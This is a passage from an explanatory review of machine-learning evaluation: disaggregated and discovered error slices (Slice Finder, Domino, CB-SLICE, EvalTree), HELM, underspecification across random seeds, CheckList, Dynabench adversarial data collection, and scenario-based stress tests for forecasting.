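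Ordinary training might also do well on DomainBed because special methods struggle with the kind of misleading signals it contains. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that these methods work best when the misleading signal is simple and shifts strongly, as in Waterbirds or a version of MNIST with coloured digits. In DomainBed-style data the signals are subtle and spread over many features, so an algorithm may be unable to separate them from the useful ones. Harmful correlations could therefore be present in the data without giving special methods an advantage. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* says that the misspecified datasets lack harmful shifts, but the later OODSelect study fits this explanation better, because it finds signs of such shifts in parts of those datasets, hidden by the average.

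### If a correlation helps on average, is it spurious?

A defender of the total score could accept all of this and still object to the word "spurious". If relying on a feature makes a model more accurate overall at a new hospital, the feature is on balance useful there. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute this view to Wenzel and colleagues, who made the narrower claim that they had seen no case where more accurate models overfitted to features that do not generalise.

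Salaudeen and colleagues answer that some harmful correlations are common everywhere. The link between gender and occupation, for example, appears in training data and in test data from most places, so a recommendation system that relies on it will look accurate on both. The system serves people badly when they do not fit the pattern, and an average score will not reveal this however many new datasets the evaluator collects.

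Both positions are reasonable, and which one applies depends on the target weights. If a hospital's patients resemble the full MIMIC-CXR collection and every error is equally serious, it should still pick the model with the best total, despite the reversed films. It may want a radiologist to check the cases where the model is weak. A clinic that mainly sees the kinds of patient in the reversed subset should choose differently, but someone first has to identify those kinds of patient.

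## How are slices chosen or found?

A clinic that wants to know which kinds of patient a model fails on can start by grouping patients using the information already in its records. If the records lack the relevant property, an evaluator has to decide in advance what to test, sort the cases by difficulty, or have an algorithm search for groups with many errors.

### Attributes already in the data

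In disaggregated evaluation, the evaluator picks a recorded attribute, such as a patient's hospital or a speaker's dialect, groups the test examples by its value and scores each group separately. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) did this in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* for a model that predicts income from the Adult census data. They used log loss, which is higher when a model gives the right answer a low probability. Guessing 50/50 every time gives a log loss of 0.69.

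| Slice | People | Log loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | -0.29 |
| Professional specialists | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| High-school graduates | 9,800 | 0.33 | -0.05 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The effect size compares the average loss μ in a slice *S* with the average among everyone outside it, *S′*, relative to the spread σ of individual losses:

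$$\phi = \frac{\mu_S - \mu_{S'}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2)/2}}$$

Whether a slice looks bad depends partly on the group it is compared with. The model has a higher loss on professional specialists than on men, but the effect size for specialists is smaller. This is because the effect size compares men with women, for whom the model does very well, and specialists with everyone else, who are still mostly men.

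Slicing by recorded properties takes little effort and gives results that are easy to understand, but it can't find a problem linked to a property that nobody recorded, such as the presence of chest drains in ChestX-ray14 images.

### A grid fixed in advance

Stanford's HELM suite began in 2022 with a list of what ought to be tested. Its designers classified uses of a language model by task, kind of text and language, chose 16 core scenarios, such as summarising English news articles, and listed seven things a user might care about: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They ran 30 models under the same conditions and covered as many combinations of scenario and measure as they could, 98 out of 112. To test robustness on film reviews, for example, they added changes such as typing errors and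 checked whether the model still judged the review correctly.

A grid lets the reader see which 14 combinations have no result, whereas an average over the available data doesn't show what is missing. But the grid can only cover uses that its designers thought of and had data for.

Stanford has since narrowed the general HELM leaderboard. HELM Capabilities, introduced in 2025, ranks models by their mean score on five scenarios covering knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, dialogue and mathematics. The 2022 version ranked models on each metric by how often they beat the others, so a lead of 0.1 points counted as much as a lead of 20. The mean score reflects the size of a lead, but the leaderboard no longer shows toxicity or fairness beside accuracy. Stanford publishes separate HELM leaderboards for areas such as safety and medicine.

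### Levels of difficulty

Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *How Robust are Model Rankings*, divide a test by difficulty. They measure difficulty in three ways: how often simple classifiers get an example right, how little it resembles the training data, and how confident the model is in its answer. The evaluator ranks the examples by one of these measures, cuts the ranking into two to seven levels and gives each level a weight *W*. A right answer earns a reward *d* and a wrong one a penalty *e*, which is usually negative. If *K* is whichever of the two applies, the score is

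$$100 \times \frac{\sum_i K_i W_i}{\sum_i d\, W_i}$$

Suppose a test has 100 easy film reviews and 100 hard ones. Model X classifies 95 easy and 60 hard reviews correctly, and model Y classifies 80 and 70 correctly, so X has the higher accuracy, at 77.5% to Y's 75%. If hard reviews count double and each wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, X scores (90 + 2 × 20)/300 = 43.3% and Y scores (60 + 2 × 40)/300 = 46.7%. The double weight reverses the order, but the penalty causes most of the drop in scores. Mishra and Arunkumar treat such drops as evidence that accuracy inflates performance, which isn't convincing because any score that subtracts points for mistakes will be lower than accuracy.

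They trained ten text classifiers on short reviews by experts and tested them on longer reviews by the public. When they gave more weight to reviews unlike the training data, nine of the ten models changed position. RoBERTa, a large language model for its time, fell from first to third, and a small older network rose from fourth to first. Spearman's rho between the two rankings was still 0.84, so most of the moves were small.

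The measures of difficulty are doubtful. The best models were right about half the time, no better than guessing between positive and negative, on the reviews that simple classifiers had marked as easiest. The measure probably had not picked out easy reviews. Mishra and Arunkumar suggest instead that large models forget how to answer easy questions, which seems less likely.

### Searching through attributes

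An evaluator with many recorded attributes may not know which combination to check. With ten attributes of five values each, there are 50 slices defined by one attribute, 1,125 defined by two and 15,000 defined by three. Slice Finder, the program that Chung and colleagues built, searches them in order, starting with the simplest:

1. It divides numerical attributes such as age into ranges.
2. It scores every slice defined by one attribute and keeps those whose effect size is above a threshold that the user sets.
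3. It tests whether the higher loss in these slices could be due to chance, with a correction for the number of tests, and reports the slices that pass.
4. It adds a second attribute to the slices that it did not report, and repeats the process until it has found as many slices as the user requested.

With a threshold of 0.3, the search would immediately report people with doctorates as a slice if the result passed the test for chance. Men, at 0.28, would fall just below the threshold, so the search would go on to narrower groups, such as men with a master's degree. It wouldn't split the doctorate slice further, because larger groups with shorter descriptions are more useful.

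To test the search, Chung and colleagues planted errors by randomly flipping labels in chosen slices. The search recovered these slices more accurately than a decision tree, which can't return overlapping slices, and much more accurately than ordinary clustering. However, each planted slice was defined by a combination of attributes, which is the kind of slice the search looks for.

### How Domino finds slices without attributes

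Photographs, X-rays and sound recordings often come with no useful attributes. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) designed Domino for this case. It uses labelled examples, a classifier's predictions for them and an image-and-text model such as CLIP, and it doesn't need access to the inside of the classifier.

First, CLIP turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several slices. Each slice has a size, a cloud of embeddings and its own typical labels and predictions. The program adjusts all of these to maximise

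$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where *z* is an image's embedding, *y* its true label, *ŷ* the classifier's prediction and *S<sub>j</sub>* slice *j*. The setting γ controls how much the errors matter. At zero, Domino groups images only by appearance, and at very high values it groups them almost entirely by label and prediction.

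For example, a classifier might miss a collapsed lung on a chest film that looks equally like the films in two slices of the same size. In each slice, 90% of the films show a collapsed lung, but the classifier answers "no collapse" for 10% of the first slice and 80% of the second. With γ at 1, the film is eight times as likely to belong to the second slice as to the first (0.9 × 0.8 against 0.9 × 0.1). The program alternates between calculating these membership probabilities and updating the slices to fit their members until the result settles.

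Finally, Domino names each slice by averaging its embeddings, subtracting the average embedding for the slice's most common class, and picking the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. For example, if a bird detector keeps reporting birds in empty skies, most images in the error slice have the label "no bird". Subtracting the average embedding of "no bird" images should leave something close to the embedding of "sky".

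For each slice, Domino returns a suggested description and a rule that scores how well an image fits the slice. The rule works on new images, unlike OODSelect's list of particular images. But it needs an image's true label, so a hospital couldn't use it to flag a patient before the diagnosis and would have to rely on the description instead.

### Do the algorithms find real problems?

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known slice on which the model did badly. They created these slices by making a subgroup rare in training, linking the label to some other feature, or adding wrong labels to a subgroup. Domino found only 36% of the slices, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods found.

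When the problem was a link between the label and another feature, the mixture model did worse than a naive method that only sorted the images by true label and prediction. The link between chest drains and collapsed lungs is a problem of this kind. An evaluator looking for it might do just as well by going through the collapsed lungs that the classifier missed, which is how a radiologist first noticed it.

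A newer comparison is less favourable to Domino. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on four image datasets with known problem groups, such as land birds photographed over water. The table gives the share of images that belonged to the known problem group, both among the ten images that best fitted each discovered slice and across the whole slice.

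| Dataset | Domino: top ten | Domino: whole slice | HiBug2: top ten | HiBug2: whole slice | CB-SLICE: top ten | CB-SLICE: whole slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 53% | 5% | 25% | 25% | 83% | 76% |
| CelebA (faces) | 61% | 49% | 60% | 58% | 84% | 66% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 75% | 58% | 40% | 34% | 91% | 86% |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 44% | 14% | 55% | 55% | 100% | 95% |

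On Waterbirds, about half of Domino's ten most typical images came from the right group, but only 5% of the whole slice did. Checking only the top ten, as the original Domino study did, can therefore make a slice look much cleaner than it is.

CB-SLICE's lead is probably smaller than it looks. The method analyses a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size", and then uses them to predict the class. It groups the classifier's errors by the concepts involved. For Waterbirds, the researchers had already included the background among the concepts, so the concepts needed to describe the problem were available from the start. CB-SLICE also sorts only the errors, whereas Domino sorts every image. This makes it easier for CB-SLICE to find slices with a high share of images from a group in which errors are common.

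Known problem groups are an imperfect standard. In Konforti and colleagues' experiment, the classifier got about 80% of land birds over water right. The background only partly explained the errors, because those in one slice came from land birds that the classifier took to be medium-sized, a feature far more common among water birds. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that error slices have no ground truth and that researchers have no standard way to evaluate methods for finding them. It also describes an experiment in which fixing one slice improved performance on other slices that overlapped with it. Several discovered slices could therefore share a single cause.

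A slice is more convincing if it predicts errors on questions that were not used to find it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this for language models in *EvalTree*. Their program uses a language model to name the skill that each test question requires, clusters the skills into a tree of broad and narrow abilities, and flags branches where accuracy is significantly low. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements right but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes. When the researchers sorted held-out questions into the same tree, models generally did worse on the flagged branches, even when the questions came from a different mathematics benchmark. Training a model on questions aimed at the weak branches raised its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training it on general mathematics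 questions.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) clusters questions by which models fail them, ignoring the questions' content. Across 18 models and 2,664 tasks, this method predicted failures with an AUC of 0.88. The result is good, but some of it may come from knowing which questions are hard, since if 17 models fail a question, the eighteenth will probably fail it too.

### Do slices help people predict errors?

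Even an accurate slice is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. A carmaker that decides its detector fails on stop signs in snow might waste months collecting photographs of snow if snow isn't the cause.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students 12 groups of photographs each. In each group, a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. Some groups came from the algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors. The students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then gathered up to 40 photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

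| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. This advantage may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used CLIP to find matching photographs and Domino also uses CLIP to form its slices.

More worryingly, a description that fitted most of a slice was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a slice fitted the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two algorithms. The algorithms look for errors, so they can pick out the failures within a group that the model usually handles well. A student who sees 20 photographs of broccoli on pizza, most of them failures, can't tell how many other pizzas the model got right. The three students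 who saw the same slice all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices. *GH-ESD* (2025) makes the related criticism that slices from methods like Domino are regions of an embedding space and often don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that users should check every description on further data before acting on it. This seems right, and checking takes much less work than fixing a problem that doesn't exist.

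People who are told about a failure pattern don't have to interpret photographs, but they still have to recognise the pattern in a new case. In an earlier experiment, teaching people the weaknesses of GPT-3.5 Turbo did not improve their accuracy in answering questions with its help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, since a person may know that the model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it alone. They repeated the experiment with 20 people and asked them only whether they would use the model for each question. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting its failures.

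The improvement was large on average but uneven. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied the patterns to questions where the patterns did not fit. Everyone answered the same questions before and after the lesson, with no untaught comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from thinking about the questions twice.

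Stringham and colleagues found that discovering the patterns was more of a problem than teaching them. They took topics on which models were known to do badly and rated how closely the automatic descriptions matched them, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Descriptions from the clustering method used in the earlier experiment averaged 2.4 to 3.1, depending on the model and subject. Descriptions from GPT-4o, which was given all the failed questions and asked what they had in common, averaged 2.9 to 4.5.

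### Is choosing slices any less arbitrary than averaging?

A defender of the average could object that every method here depends on somebody's judgement. HELM's designers chose the scenarios, Slice Finder's user sets the threshold, and Domino's user sets γ. In Mishra and Arunkumar's experiment, the winner even depended on how they divided the test. In their appendix, RoBERTa ranks first with two levels of similarity to the training data, and BERT-Base, a smaller model, ranks first with three to seven. The overall score puts the small older network first. Someone who wanted any one of these models to win could have found a reasonable-sounding scheme that ranked it first.

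The usual reply is that an average involves the same kind of judgement but makes it harder to see. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 papers on computer vision and language processing and found that most of the common metrics were fairly insensitive to the type of error. Accuracy, for example, treats a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad. It also counts every test item equally, which favours common cases over rare ones. A researcher who reports plain accuracy accepts both choices, usually without defending them.

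Dynaboard, a leaderboard that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2021, made users' priorities explicit. It measured accuracy, speed, memory use, robustness and fairness, and let users change the weight of each and see the ranking update. Ethayarajh, who had criticised leaderboards for ignoring what users value, helped design it. Someone putting a translation program on a phone could give more weight to memory use, and someone running live subtitles could give more to speed. Two users who disagreed about the best model could compare their weights to see where their priorities differed.

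Dynaboard's weights were visible, but other judgements were harder to see. Memory and accuracy have different units, so Dynaboard converted everything into points of accuracy, at a rate estimated from the models on the board. The rate therefore depended on which models people had submitted as well as on what the user wanted. "Fairness" meant that a model gave the same answer after the program swapped gendered words or replaced names with ones associated with another ethnic group. It did not measure how the model handled a dialect, however much weight a user gave it.

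The difficulty of measuring a quality also affects whether users can give it a weight. Santy and Bhattacharya (2021), in *A Discussion on Building Practical NLP Leaderboards*, support letting users choose the metrics, but note that a translation model's size is easy to report, while checking whether it preserves a sentence's meaning can require human judges. Preserving meaning matters most in a police interview or a courtroom, but a leaderboard built only from easy measurements would not let users give it any weight.

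So the reply holds only for the choices that a leaderboard exposes. It is less clear whether adjustable weights lead to better decisions. Mishra and Arunkumar gave a similar tool to 32 software developers and testing managers, who estimated that it would cut their development and testing effort by 41% on average. The study did not check whether the models they chose with the tool worked better in use.

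## What does a stress test show that an ordinary test set does not?

A stress test can include new examples, whereas slicing only regroups those already in the test set. A stress test can also reveal differences between models that score almost identically on an ordinary test set.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Epidemics show how models can agree on the data and still differ. In a standard model of infectious disease, the number of infected people *I* at first grows at the rate

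$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

where β measures how quickly an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is the average number of days that people stay infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference β − 1/*D*. If that is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 fits the counts, and so does β = 0.7 with *D* = 2. Both fits would also predict a held-out day from the same early weeks equally well. But with *D* = 10, 30% of the population has the disease at the peak, and with *D* = 2 less than 5% does.

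In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020; journal version 2022), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues use this kind of epidemic forecast to introduce underspecification, in which many models perform equally well on held-out data for the training task but behave differently under other conditions. They argue that this is common in machine learning.

If a training procedure is underspecified, small chance differences in training determine which of the equally good models it returns. To look for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the network's starting weights. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. They then tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which applies artificial corruptions to the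 ImageNet test photographs, and on ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table uses the strongest setting of each corruption.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
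| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

On pixelated photographs, a copy one standard deviation above the average gets 22% right, and a copy one standard deviation below gets 17%. A developer could not have identified the better copy from ordinary accuracy alone, because none of the correlations between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted photographs was statistically distinguishable from zero.

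Their language experiment used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy in 20 separate runs, which produced 100 models. All 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test. The researchers then ran about a dozen stress tests. Some contained spelling errors or irrelevant phrases, and one, HANS, used sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning. The rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and stress-test accuracy ranged from -0.07 to 0.43.

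An earlier experiment gave a more extreme result. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times and got scores between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test set. One of their stress tests used pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the correct answer is that the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the 100 runs.

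Underspecification differs from the problem of the chest drain in the pneumothorax films. A drain helps predict the label in the training data, so the most accurate model for that data will use it whatever the seed. With underspecification, some of the equally accurate models avoid the shortcut, and a stress test can identify them. The remedy can therefore be as simple as training several copies with different seeds and keeping one that does well on the test.

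Underspecification does not contradict accuracy on the line either. The models in Miller and colleagues' plots ranged from poor to excellent, and over that range ordinary test accuracy predicts much of the difference in accuracy on shifted data. The models here all have nearly the same ordinary test accuracy, and the stress test measures how much their performance still varies.

D'Amour and colleagues ran their five BERT copies on StereoSet, which measures how far a language model prefers stereotyped sentences to equally sensible alternatives. The copies' overall scores differed by up to 3.35 points. The top six models on the public leaderboard were closer together than that, even though they differed in size, design and training data, so a model's place on that leaderboard could have depended on its random seed.

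Some of the difference between seeds may be luck in the choice of test examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 copies of a smaller image classifier and estimated how much their accuracies would differ on an unlimited supply of images. The standard deviation was 0.034 points for ordinary ImageNet photographs, 0.071 for Recht and colleagues' re-collected ones and 0.257 for sketches of the same objects. So the small differences between seeds on the ordinary test were mostly luck. Those on the sketches were real but modest, since the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be just over one point apart. The seed clearly matters much more for pixelation or swapped subjects than for sketches, and nobody has a general rule for predicting which stress tests will show a large spread.

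### CheckList and tests of single abilities

A developer who wants to use a stress test has to decide what to stress. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed an approach from software engineering, where programmers check each function of a program separately. Their method, CheckList, starts with a list of abilities that a language task requires, such as knowing the vocabulary, coping with typing errors and understanding negation. For each ability, the tester writes up to three kinds of test:

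- A minimum-functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. A program that classifies the sentiment of customers' messages should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a message to an airline, and checks that the answer stays the same.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer one way if at all. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its score more positive.

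The tester then uses a template to turn each idea into hundreds of cases. "I didn't love the food" becomes a pattern with slots for the negation, the verb and the noun, and a program fills the slots with every combination from prepared lists. A second language model can suggest words for the lists. Each test produces a failure rate, the share of cases on which the model being tested gives an unacceptable answer.

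In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran the tests on sentiment programs sold by three companies, and on BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on film reviews.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Minimum functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
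| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

These programs are long out of date, but the comparison with ordinary test data is still useful. About 18% of the film reviews in the ordinary test contained a negation, and BERT got 91.5% of them right, almost as high as its overall accuracy. Checking these reviews separately would have revealed no problem, probably because most real reviews with a "not" also contain plenty of other clues. The sentences built for the stress test give the model only the negation to go on.

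A failure rate of 100% on one template may be a single mistake repeated hundreds of times, and it doesn't measure how often customers write such sentences. Some failures also come from the set-up. BERT failed 94.6% of the tests with neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but its training data had only positive and negative labels, so it couldn't have learned the neutral one. Invariance tests are attractive because they need no correct answers, but they only check consistency, so a program that called every message positive would pass them all.

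The team behind Microsoft's sentiment program spent about five hours with CheckList, thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20. They found many bugs they had not known about, even though customers had long been using the program and reporting errors. In a more controlled study, 18 people with experience in language technology spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs they thought worth investigating. Those given the list of abilities, which is free to use, found 5.5, and those who also had the templates found 6.2. The groups had only six people each, but the difference is large, and most of it came from the list.

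### Dynabench and people who try to fool a model

CheckList still depends on somebody thinking of the right ability to test. Dynabench, a website that Facebook's AI researchers built with several universities, lets people search for failures by trial and error. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe the procedure for natural language inference roughly as follows:

1. A person sees a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction".
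2. The person writes a sentence that really does contradict the passage but that the model might misjudge.
3. The model answers immediately, so the person can try again if it gets the sentence right.
4. Other people check the sentences that fooled the model, to make sure that the model was wrong and not the writer.
5. The organisers use the collected sentences to test models and train a better one, which the next round of writers then tries to fool.

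In a predecessor of this task, models that scored above 90% on the standard datasets scored no more than 50% on the second and third rounds, where guessing among three answers would score 33%. When Dynabench began, people had confirmed a model error on about 33% of all collected examples for inference, 34% for question answering, 35% for sentiment and 44% for hate speech detection.

Kiela and colleagues conclude from these rates that language processing was far from solved. The examples show that failures were easy to find in 2021, but the rate depends on the writers as well as the model. Crowd workers in later rounds of the forerunner fooled the model less than once in ten attempts, and Kiela and colleagues expected trained linguists to fool it much more often. A rate of 33% therefore doesn't mean that the model would misjudge a third of sentences in ordinary use.

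Adversarial collection can also distort rankings. Suppose models A and B each get 90% of ordinary questions right and make unrelated mistakes. If the organisers keep only questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% on the new test and B scores about 90%, although neither is better. Kiela and colleagues suggest collecting questions against several different models. They add that results on the forerunner's data did not differ dramatically between models, so the real distortion is probably much smaller than in this example. It would still be unwise to rank a model that the question writers targeted alongside one that they didn't.

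They discuss several other weaknesses. Sentences that people write to fool a model may be unnatural, so the sentiment team gave writers a real review to edit, which produced more varied language than starting from scratch. Writers may concentrate on one weakness until later models forget how to handle older ones, so a fair test should include all previous rounds. Each example in the forerunner cost about $1 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for ordinary datasets. Scores from different rounds aren't comparable, but *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by having developers upload the model itself, so that the organisers can run old models on new data.

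### Scenarios with adjustable severity

In *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) proposed a test format that would show how bad conditions have to get before a model breaks. A CheckList failure rate or a sentence that fooled a model doesn't show this. Time-series forecasting predicts future values, such as electricity demand, from past ones. Its benchmarks usually report the average error on held-out data, sometimes after adding random noise. Zhao and colleagues point out that real failures have more structure. When Winter Storm Uri struck Texas in February 2021, demand for heating reached a record, power stations froze and sensors failed, each problem contributing to the next in a way that independent random noise cannot reproduce.

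They propose that each test case should record how somebody made it. The evaluator starts with a real history *X* and the values *Y* that followed it, and applies a failure operator φ, a rule that turns normal data into data from a described scenario. The parameters Θ control the operator, for example by setting the height of a surge in demand. A further rule, κ, converts the parameters into a difficulty score δ:

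$$\tilde{X} = \phi(X;\Theta), \qquad \delta = \kappa(\Theta)$$

The evaluator then reports the expected error separately for each setting of the parameters:

$$\mathrm{eval}(f,\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(\tilde{X}),\,\tilde{Y}\big)\mid\Theta\big]$$

Here *Ỹ* is the correct answer under the scenario, which equals *Y* if only the input is faulty. The ordinary expected error averages over the whole test distribution, whereas the stress-test error is a curve or surface that shows where the error rises.

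Zhao and colleagues require a disturbance's adjustable parameters to be recognisable to an expert in the field, combine with one another, describe a cause rather than a statistical summary, and raise the difficulty score predictably. They also want every benchmark to cover brief events in one series, broken links between series that each look normal on their own, lasting changes, and failures that spread.

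The position paper reports no experiment in its main text, so the following example of how the format would work is invented. On an ordinary afternoon, a town's electricity demand is 80 units at 2 pm, 84 at 3 pm, 90 at 4 pm, 96 at 5 pm and 100 at 6 pm. Yesterday's demand at 6 pm was 98. At 5 pm, two simple methods forecast demand for 6 pm. One repeats the latest available reading, and the other repeats yesterday's 6 pm reading.

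The scenario is a sudden heatwave that also disables sensors. Its parameters are the surge *a* and the number of lost readings *m*. The operator multiplies today's demand from 3 pm onwards by 1 + *a*, including the 6 pm value to be forecast, and then deletes the last *m* readings before the forecast. The difficulty score is the average of *a*/30% and *m*/3.

| Severity | Surge | Readings lost | Difficulty score | Demand at 6 pm | Error of latest reading | Error of yesterday's reading |
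|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 4 | 2 |
| Mild | 10% | 1 | 0.33 | 110 | 11 | 12 |
| Moderate | 20% | 2 | 0.67 | 120 | 19.2 | 22 |
| Severe | 30% | 3 | 1 | 130 | 50 | 32 |

Yesterday's reading is the better forecast on a normal day. In a mild or moderate heatwave, the latest reading is slightly better because it includes part of the surge. In a severe heatwave it is much worse, because the last available reading was taken at 2 pm, before the surge began. A grid operator could therefore switch methods when the third sensor reading goes missing.

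Because the operator has separate parameters, the evaluator can also test each part of the scenario alone. For the latest-reading method, the severe surge without lost readings raises the error from 4 to 5.2, and three lost readings without a surge raise it to 20. Adding both increases to the original 4 would give an error of 21.2, but the two faults together give 50, so testing one fault at a time would have badly underestimated the danger.

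The separate tests also show a weakness in the difficulty score. A severe surge alone and three lost readings alone both score 0.5, but using the latest reading gives a much lower error in the surge (5.2 against 32), while using yesterday's reading gives a much lower error when sensors fail (2 against 20). A graph of error against the difficulty score would mix these opposite results, so the evaluator should report error against the parameters themselves.

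### Is a more severe scenario always harder?

Zhao and colleagues require the difficulty score to rise with the parameters, but a designer can guarantee this by choosing a suitable formula, whether or not models do worse at the higher settings. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested two forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on nine changes of condition in road-traffic data, such as from weekdays to weekends. They measured the severity of each change by how far the readings moved. In seven of the nine cases, the models did as well as before or better. In one dataset, the change to weekends scored lowest for severity but raised error by up to 29%.

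The mismatch has a neat explanation. Both models rescale each stretch of history by its own mean and spread before forecasting, and reverse the rescaling afterwards. For such a model *f*, any positive *a* and any *b*,

$$f(ax + b) = a\,f(x) + b$$

If weekend traffic were half of weekday traffic at every hour, the forecast would halve too, and the error relative to traffic would stay the same. A severity score based on the raw readings would still show a large change. The surge in the electricity example begins partway through the history, so it changes the shape of the curve as well as its height, and rescaling doesn't remove it.

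This means that designers should check their severity scale against several models before calling one level harder than another. It doesn't refute the proposal, since Bishi and colleagues measured differences between existing datasets and did not set an operator's parameters.

### Are built scenarios realistic?

One objection to building failures for a test is that they are only a researcher's guess at what real ones look like, so benchmarks should use documented incidents. Zhao and colleagues reply that realism depends on whether a test preserves the structure of a failure, not on whether the failure happened. They add that documented failures are too rare to test a model thoroughly.

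The point about rarity is convincing, but the point about structure assumes that the designer already knows which structure matters. In the electricity example, precise parameters would be useless if heatwaves in that town never affected the sensors.

The designer could check this by working with the operator to reconstruct a past incident, then comparing the models' errors on the reconstruction with their errors on the real incident.

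SensorFault-Bench, a benchmark from May 2026, shows how much designers can do without that check. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) applied eight sensor faults to four real datasets, including wind-turbine and traffic data. Each fault has a severity scale from 0 to 1. At full severity, the missing-data fault removes half of the history. Studies of real sensors guided the choice of faults, but the team set several of the upper limits, and the even spread of severities, to make datasets comparable, not to match how often faults occur. They therefore recommend screening models with the benchmark, then testing them on a system's own recorded faults. That seems the right use for any built scenario. This approach also makes the gap that Zhao and colleagues describe narrower than they suggest, although SensorFault-Bench applies only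 one fault at a time and would miss the combined effect in the heatwave example.

In the image experiments, the 50 copies of ResNet-50 differed far more on pixelated photographs than on ObjectNet's real ones. A developer who tested only on artificial corruptions could therefore overestimate how much the random seed matters in practice.

### Training against the test

Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less useful once people start optimising for it. If a benchmark publishes its scenarios and parameters, developers can train on them, and scores will rise even if the models get no better at handling anything else.

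*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) describes a test of training methods that had improved scores on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted images. The researchers built 30 new corruptions, picked the ten least like those in ImageNet-C and tested the models on them. The improvements carried over inconsistently and usually poorly.

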